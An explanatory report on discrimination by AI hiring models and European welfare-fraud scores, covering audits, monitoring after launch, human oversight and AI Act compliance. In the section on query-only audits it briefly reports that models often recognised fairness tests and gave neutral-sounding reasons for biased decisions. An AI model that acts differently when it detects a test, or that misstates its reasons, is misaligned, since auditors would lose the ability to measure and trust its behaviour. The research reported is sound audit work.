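The best-known early study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested three models that turn texts into numbers and rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of comparisons and female-associated names in 11.1%. Black men fared worst, and in some analyses they were at a disadvantage in every comparison.

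Most later studies tested models that read a CV and answer in words, and many of them found the opposite. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran a simple test in which they told models not to discriminate. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, showed little bias. When they kept that instruction but added realistic details, such as a company's name, its description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

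Gao and colleagues compared fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to short profiles of applicants for 6,006 American entry-level jobs. The earliest model, GPT-3.5, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. Most later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

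The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' efforts to make models less prejudiced caused it. The evidence for the later models is strong, but the study includes only one model from the earlier generation. The cause is also uncertain because the study did not examine how developers trained the models. Of two Llama models released four months apart, the smaller favoured Black applicants by 3.0 points, while the larger showed no clear gap.

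Vohra and Ravikiran found even less bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.05 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, but shortlisted both groups about equally often.

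Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black applicants by 1.0 point. Vohra and Ravikiran reported the shortlisting gap only for all five models combined, with an interval from 0.5 points against Black applicants to 0.2 points in their favour. Both results can be right, because an average across models can hide a gap in one of them. The studies also used different instructions, and Vohra and Ravikiran had only twelve basic CVs for hiring.

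Keita and colleagues tested five mostly older models and got a different result again. Every model gave men higher salary estimates, by about 1% to 3%, although the lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men. A model may therefore favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when suggesting pay, but the studies cannot confirm this because they used different CVs and signals.

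The wording of the job advertisement can also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, reviews earlier research and finds that scores favouring women are widespread. But it also cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered wording of advertisements in male-dominated fields. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in vacancies. When an advertisement contained subtly exclusionary language, models playing Black job seekers gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8 out of 10 for both sexes. The ratings measure simulated interest, so they do not show that the models would reject Black applicants.

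For an employer in the EU, a gap can be unlawful whichever group it favours, since rejecting a man because of his sex is also direct discrimination. The employer also cannot rely on a published result for the model inside its hiring software. These studies used general models with the researchers' own instructions, while a vendor adds its own instructions and filters, and the employer adds its job advertisements. Karvonen and Marks showed that a few such details can create a gap where a simpler test found almost none. An auditor should therefore test the finished product, set up as the employer uses it.

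### Three European welfare scores

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate, and suspended it after the city's own court of audit warned of possible bias. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED had unusually deep access, because they obtained both the model and its training data. They could change one characteristic of a recipient at a time and recalculate the score. *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, published in 2023, reports that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score.

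The Swedish Social Insurance Agency disclosed much less about the model it used to check benefit claims from parents of sick children. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead obtained figures from the inspectorate that oversees the agency, covering people the agency had investigated in 2017. Some of these people had been chosen at random, so the journalists could estimate how often the model wrongly selected each group. In November 2024 they reported that it disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes. Without access to the model, they could not trace the disparity to particular inputs. The agency maintained that the system complied with Swedish law, while Amnesty International called for it to be shut down.

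France's national family-benefits fund, Cnaf, scores claimants by their risk of having been overpaid. Outsiders first got old code for the score and only later learned how it affected different groups. After Cnaf released parts of its old source code, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published a report on the score in November 2023. *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a later question to the government from Couturier, a member of parliament, describes an older version of the software. That version gave each variable a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, added these up and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. Anyone can use such code to calculate a score for an invented household, but not to find out how many real households of each kind the system selects.

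Cnaf's own statisticians supplied that information in October 2025, when they compared the 5% of claimants with the highest scores with claimants as a whole. Cnaf gave the study to its ethics committee, which includes some organisations that were already suing Cnaf. According to La Quadrature du Net's court brief, *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the study found that single mothers and households with a member from outside the EU were overrepresented among the highest scores. The brief also quotes Cnaf's reply that the study was not reliable or significant.

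A possible weakness is that the study covered the top 5%, while Cnaf used the score to check only about 1.9% of households in 2021. La Quadrature du Net argues that the disparity is very unlikely to disappear within that smaller group. This is plausible, especially since officials check almost all files in the top 1%, according to the ethics committee's minutes. Counting the people who were checked would show whether the disparity remains.

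In January 2026 Cnaf introduced a new model and, for the first time, published the source code of a version in use. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the developers left out nationality, sex and address to reduce the risk of discrimination. But the statisticians' study had also covered the new model, and La Quadrature du Net reports that the same groups were overrepresented. If so, other variables acted as proxies for those Cnaf removed.

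The published code gives odds ratios for each variable, the factors by which a characteristic multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. For periods before the introduction of pre-filled income declarations, the factor is 2.7 for receiving more than €250 a month in in-work benefit, 1.5 for having a child over 19 and 1.3 for having a partner without work. Together they multiply the odds by about 5.3, so a household that would otherwise have a 2% risk would get a score of about 10%. For a household earning twice the minimum wage, the factor is 0.5.

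Cnaf defends the use of economic circumstances as unavoidable and stresses that officials make the final decision. It also points out that the score triggers less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks a year. Most of the 31.5 million are automatic data comparisons. Of the 2.5 million checks in which officials examine documents or meet the claimant, the score triggers 6.5%, or about 160,000.

In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn Cnaf's refusal to abandon the score. They allege direct and indirect discrimination, partly on grounds, such as economic vulnerability, that French law protects but the EU directives do not. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) urged the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice. La Quadrature du Net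 expected a hearing that spring. In April, Cnaf was still presenting the new model as its tool for targeting checks.

The claimants did not have the code of the 2018 version, which Cnaf was using when they sued. La Quadrature du Net requested that code in January 2026. Publication of the new code therefore helps outsiders test future decisions more than past ones.

### Whether queries alone are enough

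*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send queries and read the answers. Auditors who can examine a model's internal calculations can search for failures more effectively and explain them better. Access to training data, documents and the developer's own test results also helps them decide what to test. With queries alone, they may never try the combination of inputs that produces a biased result.

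*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit. According to the paper, query access works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and produces answers that faithfully reflect how a system would behave in practice. Developers have an interest in limiting access because a copied model could end up with a competitor, training data may contain personal information, and documents may reveal trade secrets.

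Later experiments cast doubt on this last claim. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked all four applicants equally in every case, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. When the researchers disguised the test by also varying qualifications, the models identified it unprompted as a fairness test only 2% of the time. Better queries can therefore solve part of the problem without deeper access.

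The study by Karvonen and Marks supports both sides. They found the gaps with realistic queries. Reading the models' written reasoning did not help, because the models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions. But the researchers reduced the bias and learned more about its cause by using the internal calculations of open models, which anyone can download.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks calculated the average numbers for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference as the model's internal marker of race. They did the same for sex. While the model read a CV, they shifted its numbers to the midpoint between the two groups, so the marker no longer distinguished them. The gap in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and was always below 2.5.

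The method also helped to explain why some models treated candidates differently if their CVs mentioned a historically Black university such as Howard instead of Georgetown or Emory. Queries could not show whether the models were reacting to race or to the universities' prestige. Neutralising the marker of race, which the researchers had derived from unrelated texts, greatly reduced the difference, so race was probably a large part of the reason.

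How much access an auditor needs depends on the question and the system. Queries are enough to show that a hiring tool treats two names differently. Cnaf's score uses a simple formula, so an auditor can explain every result from its published code, but the code and internal numbers of a large language model explain little without specialised analysis. Design documents would show why a developer chose a particular input, but they may not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, especially for training and test data.

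## Checking outcomes once the system is in use

A test before launch covers one set of applicants, one cut-off score and one version of a system. Any of these can change once an employer or welfare office starts using the system, so one that passed its tests can still discriminate.

Suppose a hiring tool deducts points for career breaks and its provider tests it on recent graduates. Hardly any graduates have taken a break, so men and women score alike. If an employer then uses the same software to recruit experienced managers, women will score lower, because more women than men in that group have taken breaks. The employer may also raise the cut-off if it gets many applications, which can widen the relative gap between the groups' selection rates.

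Gaps between groups can also grow over time. If a fraud-detection system sends officials mainly to one group's files, they will find most of their new cases in that group, and a model retrained on those cases will flag the group even more. Algorithm Audit found a similar "magnifying-glass effect" in the Dutch student-grant checks, where officials checked students with a non-European background more often and therefore detected more misuse among them.

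Staff can create a gap by acting on a system's output differently for different groups. Suppose a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, and recruiters invite 90% of the recommended men but 70% of the recommended women. The company then interviews 270 men and 210 women, an impact ratio of 0.78, although a test of the tool alone would show no gap. In the student-grant case, among students whom the system had rated low risk, officials selected those with a non-European background 1.8 times as often as those of Dutch origin.

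### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

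The developers knew about the childcare benefits scandal and took many precautions. They chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual inputs. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, and assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry for the model, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Staff also received training and instructions on not trusting the model too much.

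The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, opposed the project. Its comments led the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### The bias found before launch

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

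| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.5 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.8 |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. The gap on that measure is smaller than the gap in the false positive rate, shown in the third row. Judging by the figures, officials considered 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others worth investigating. The city's measure includes these people in the denominator, which lowers the result more for the non-Dutch applicants. If officials had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the measure would therefore have understated the harm.

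Even so, the measure showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose officials had considered 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants worth investigating. If each of those 60 non-Western cases counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25, both sets have a total weight of 50. Reversing these weights for Western applicants removes the association between nationality and suspicion from the training data.

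After this reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Among the people flagged, the share who were wrongly flagged also differed more between nationalities than before.

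### The live pilot

The city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Its register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Both biases were the reverse of the original model's.

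A badly chosen cut-off probably explains why the system flagged too many applications. Officials had considered more than half of the cases in the training data worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have corrected this, but Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias had reversed.

The gap may be partly due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the z-score would be only 1.4, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the z-score would be 2.8 and chance would be an unlikely explanation. At the lower rates, the city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex to detect the gap reliably, which is roughly a year of applications at the pilot's pace.

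Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, but conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

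Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists tested the city's system without seeing individual records, which data protection law prevented the city from sharing. The journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back only totals. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and some figures differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain.

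The people involved drew different lessons. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that no technical correction could justify using people's past behaviour to predict what they would do. He had also warned that correcting for nationality could disadvantage migrant women. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, objected that officials had treated political questions, such as what kind of profiling is acceptable, as items on a checklist.

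Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. Their objection is strong because the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. But while the caseworkers' bias is a reason to monitor them too, it doesn't justify keeping a model that investigated more people without finding problems more reliably.

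### Why equal hit rates can hide discrimination

Amsterdam could calculate its chosen measure from the number of applicants and the results of its investigations. To calculate how much fraud a system misses, an office also needs to know whether the people it did not investigate committed fraud. It usually doesn't have this information, because it records fraud only among the people it investigates.

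Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each include 500 (5%) who have committed fraud. A system flags 1,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, and officials investigate everyone flagged. In both groups, they find that 10% of the people flagged have committed fraud.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraud found | 100 | 200 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 10% |
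| Honest people flagged | 900 of 9,500 (9.5%) | 1,800 of 9,500 (18.9%) |
| Fraud missed | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

Honest people in group B were twice as likely to be investigated as honest people in group A, while people who committed fraud in group A were more likely to get away with it. Base rates cannot explain this, since both groups commit fraud at the same rate. Yet because the hit rates (called precision in earlier sections) are equal, officials seem to have had equally good grounds for investigating both groups. The office may even wrongly conclude that group B commits twice as much fraud, because it found twice as many cases there.

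To discover this, the office can investigate 1,000 people chosen at random from each group, whatever their scores. It should find about 50 cases of fraud in each group. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their fraud rates is about 2 percentage points, small enough to rule out that group B's rate is twice group A's. With only 100 people from each group, the margin would be about 6 points and the office could not rule this out.

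If the random checks instead found 50 cases in group A and 100 in group B, there would be about 1,000 fraudulent people in group B, and the system would catch 20% of them, the same share as in group A. The higher number of investigations would then match a higher rate of fraud. But the system would still flag honest people in group B about twice as often as those in group A, so the office would have to justify that burden.

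Investigators should not know whether the system flagged a file or it was picked for a random check, because they may otherwise search the flagged files harder. Random checks also burden honest people, so an office should run no more of them than it needs for a reliable answer.

### Random checks in Sweden

The figures journalists obtained on the Swedish benefits model show the same problem in practice. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analysed 5,082 cases that the model selected in 2017 and 1,047 that the Social Insurance Agency selected at random. The hit rate was only 1.08 times as high for men as for women. But the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, and the random checks showed that women made no more mistakes. Women with correct claims were more than 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as men with correct claims.

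Hit rates were even more misleading in the comparison by origin. Among people whose claims were correct, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. Yet the hit rate was 1.2 times as high for people with a foreign background, so an official looking only at hit rates might have concluded that the model was too lenient towards them.

The agency later designed its own fairness test, which compares each group's share of a random sample with its share of the people the model selected. A group passes unless its share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. The model could raise women's share from 50% to 80%, selecting four times as many women as men, and still pass. In the worked example above, group B would also pass, since its share rises from 50% to 67%.

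If a group fails the first step, the agency compares the group's share of the people selected with its share of those who had made mistakes, and allows a difference of 10 percentage points. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only the group with higher education failed the first step, and it passed the second, so the model would have needed no correction. It is unclear whether the agency ever used the test.

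Random checks cannot show how much fraud there is if officials define it badly. The Swedish agency treated a claim as fraudulent if it contained at least two days of wrongly paid benefit, without establishing whether the parent had intended to cheat. Nearly a quarter of the claims with mistakes were fraudulent by that definition, but the share would have been just over 6% with a threshold of four days.

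The agency's inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment, but the agency rejected the inspectorate's methods. The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model about a month before it replied to IMY in September. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that IMY then closed the case because the risks had ended. IMY therefore did not decide whether the model had been lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the AI Act.

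### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

The Swedish agency argued that being wrongly selected more often was not a disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. But the investigation itself is a burden. The agency's argument also depends on people correcting a biased system. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do so in a study with 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking.

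For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes and to decide how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well a job applicant would work or how much a borrower would repay. A "generic" version used sex and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out both characteristics, which lowered accuracy from about 91% to 85%.

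The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair model and a third had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. Without advice, they had favoured women over men. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias, partly because the professionals still favoured applicants from their own country.

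Even when a model clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias, the tendency to trust it too much. But the generic model's advice consistently favoured one sex, so even this weak influence changed which sex the professionals favoured overall.

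The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first conclusion well, but it does not show that reviewers make a biased system worse. Since reviewers often ignored the generic model, their choices were probably less biased than its recommendations. The setting was also artificial, because real recruiters judge more than six characteristics, usually get no explicit warning that a tool may discriminate, and may have to explain why they rejected the tool's advice.

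In interviews with 13 of the participants, the researchers found that professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Evidence from real workplaces is limited. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by both together.

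An organisation can collect some of this evidence itself by recording the system's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any difference. It can then see whether a gap comes from the tool or from the staff. In the hiring example at the start of this section, the records would show that the tool recommended men and women equally, but recruiters rejected recommended women more often than recommended men.

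### What the AI Act requires after launch

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The provider must use this data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on bias. If the system continues to learn after launch, Article 15 also requires the provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, as in the fraud example.

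The provider depends on its customers, the deployers, for much of this information, since only they know whom they hired or refused. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide such data, so a provider that wants to monitor outcomes should write data sharing into its contracts. A provider reluctant to monitor outcomes may claim that its customers never sent any data.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to competent people. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. But if the instructions cover only technical faults, an employer may monitor whether the software works and not whom it rejects.

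Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. Six months may be too short to collect enough decisions about a small group, or to show that a gap persists. The logs need not contain anyone's ethnic origin or, in most cases, the reviewer's final decision. An organisation that keeps only what the Act requires may therefore be unable to calculate selection rates by group.

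The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination in hiring. A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The provider must normally report the incident to the authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within two days if the breach is widespread (broadly, one that harms people in several member states). The provider must also investigate the incident and correct the problem.

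This duty is harder to apply to discrimination than to an accident. A deployer may be able to justify a gap between groups, so the provider has to make a legal judgement about its own product, and it has an interest in concluding that no breach occurred. A company that never compares groups may not discover anything to report. Amsterdam noticed the new bias only because it had decided in advance to compare wrongly flagged applicants by sex and nationality. It did not compare them by whether they had children, and the journalists found that gap.

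Few people see the monitoring results. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which authorities can request but the public cannot. When a market surveillance authority receives a report about a breach of fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as the equality body. The Act does not require the provider or the deployer to publish its monitoring results or send them to the people the system assessed.

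Voluntary disclosure can be incomplete. The Municipality of Amsterdam marked Smart Check as "out of use" in its register, but the entry still describes the model as fairer and more effective than caseworkers and omits the pilot's results. In Britain, where the AI Act does not apply, the welfare department found statistically significant disparities in a model that selected benefit claims for investigation. According to Computer Weekly, the findings became public through a freedom-of-information request.

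Regulators may also struggle to keep up with systems that change quickly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks by authorities are poorly suited to AI agents, and that effective supervision needs technical expertise that governments find hard to provide. An authority that examines a recruitment agent once a year will mostly depend on what the provider and the employer recorded between examinations.

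## Following a provider's self-assessment through the AI Act

Merel, a fictional company with 60 employees and a turnover of €8 million, has developed software that ranks job applicants. It plans to launch the software in January 2028, a month after the AI Act's requirements for hiring systems start to apply. Before the launch, Merel has to classify the software, test it, document the tests and declare that it complies with the Act. It does not need an outsider's approval for any of these steps.

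### Deciding whether the software is high-risk

Annex III lists software for sorting job applications as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if its limited role means it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Such a system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for a person's assessment.

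Merel's software cannot qualify for the exemption, even if recruiters make every final choice, because it profiles applicants. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate people, for example by predicting how well they will work, and the exemption never covers it. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify.

A company that claims the exemption avoids the bias checks described below, but it must write down its reasons before launch, show them to national authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. In 2026 the European Union shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register, which it called "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Journalists and equality bodies can at least see who has claimed the exemption. An authority that disagrees with a company's classification can order the company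 to comply with the rules, and can fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid them.

Guidance on which systems count as high-risk is late. The Commission had to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). It released the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May and, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. According to the draft text on general principles, the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines help companies decide whether the requirements for high-risk systems apply to them. The Commission will publish separate guidelines on how to meet those requirements.

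### Choosing an acceptable gap

Article 9 requires Merel to manage risks throughout the software's life. Merel has to identify how the software could harm fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, in normal use and foreseeable misuse. It then has to reduce these risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the software against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.

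Suppose Merel decides that an impact ratio of at least 0.80 is acceptable. It runs the software on past applications from 4,000 men and 4,000 women, and the software shortlists 960 men (24%) and 800 women (20%). The ratio is 0.83, so the software passes, although it shortlisted 160 fewer women than men. If Merel had chosen a threshold of 0.90, the software would have failed.

Setting the threshold in advance prevents Merel from adjusting it to fit the result. But Article 9 requires only that the threshold be "appropriate to the intended purpose", and nobody outside Merel has to agree that 0.80 is appropriate. The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by DIN, the German standards institute.

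### Checking the data

Article 10(2)(f) requires Merel to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Under point (g), it must take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. For example, Merel might find that most of its examples come from engineering firms that hired few women, and add records from other employers. Article 4a allows Merel to use data on ethnic origin for these checks if necessary, under strict conditions.

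Both points concern the data rather than the software's decisions, and balanced data do not guarantee equal selection rates. The duty to measure outcomes is less direct. It comes from the tests in Article 9 and from Annex IV, which requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to assess "potentially discriminatory impacts" and dated, signed test reports. A provider that reads the Act narrowly could therefore examine its data thoroughly but do little to compare selection rates.

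If Merel builds its product on another company's language model, it probably cannot examine the model's training data. The amended Article 25 requires Merel and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that Merel needs to comply. With 60 employees, Merel may have little bargaining power, but it can still test the finished product.

### The Annex VI procedure and the CE mark

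Article 17 requires Merel to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures that specify, for example, when staff test the software, how they manage data and who is responsible. The 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version, which previously only the very smallest could use.

Merel then carries out the conformity assessment in Annex VI, known as internal control, which consists of three checks:

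1. Merel verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management and data.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the software, and its plan for monitoring the software after launch, match the documentation.

Annex VI does not require a new bias test or a reviewer from outside the development team. A careful employee could find that a test report is missing, or that the team tested an older version of the system than the one the company plans to sell. The procedure is much less likely to reveal that 0.80 was a poor threshold, because the company that chose it also judges whether it was appropriate.

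After these checks, Merel signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the software complies and that Merel takes sole responsibility for the declaration. It then adds a digital CE mark, the same mark that manufacturers put on toys. An employer who sees this mark on hiring software knows only that the provider has declared it compliant. Finally, Merel registers itself and the software in the EU database.

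| Document | What it contains about bias | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the risk management file | Chosen measures and thresholds, data checks, test reports | Authorities on request |
| Quality management procedures | How and when staff test, and who is responsible | Authorities on request |
| Instructions for use | Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | Customers, and the public through the database |
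| Declaration of conformity | A statement that the software complies | The public through the database |
| Database entry | Purpose, types of input and basic logic, but no test results | The public |

The public is most likely to learn about a gap between groups from the instructions for use. Merel could publish the shortlisting rates of 24% and 20% there. But it could also decide that such detail is not "appropriate", or report only how accurate the software is for each sex, which might reveal no gap.

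Merel must keep the documentation for ten years. An authority can ask for it at any time, and an equality body can request it through the market surveillance authority, but neither has to read it before the software goes on sale. A provider that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies, so Merel would pay at most €240,000.

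Merel has to repeat the assessment if it makes a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the software keeps learning after launch, changes that Merel described beforehand in the documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

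### When a biometric system needs an outside check

In Annex III, only biometric systems may need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation officially designated to do such assessments. A feature that only confirms that the person taking Merel's online test is the applicant is not one of the biometric systems listed there.

The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years. If police, migration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

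A provider of a biometric system can use Annex VI instead of this outside assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover the Act's requirements. It needs a notified body if these do not exist or if it has applied only part of them. In late 2026 there were no harmonised standards for the requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight. If these standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has not adopted substitutes, every new biometric system on the list will need an outside assessment until one or the other is available.

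Merel could not obtain an equivalent official certificate even if it wanted one. The amended Act lists codes for the types of system that a notified body may assess, and among the uses in Annex III, only biometrics has codes. Merel can still hire a private auditor, but the auditor's report would have no official status in the conformity assessment. The Commission can require outside assessment for other uses in future.

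### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some of Merel's customers to make their own assessment before they first use the software. They must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could cause and how people will oversee it. They must also describe what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints.

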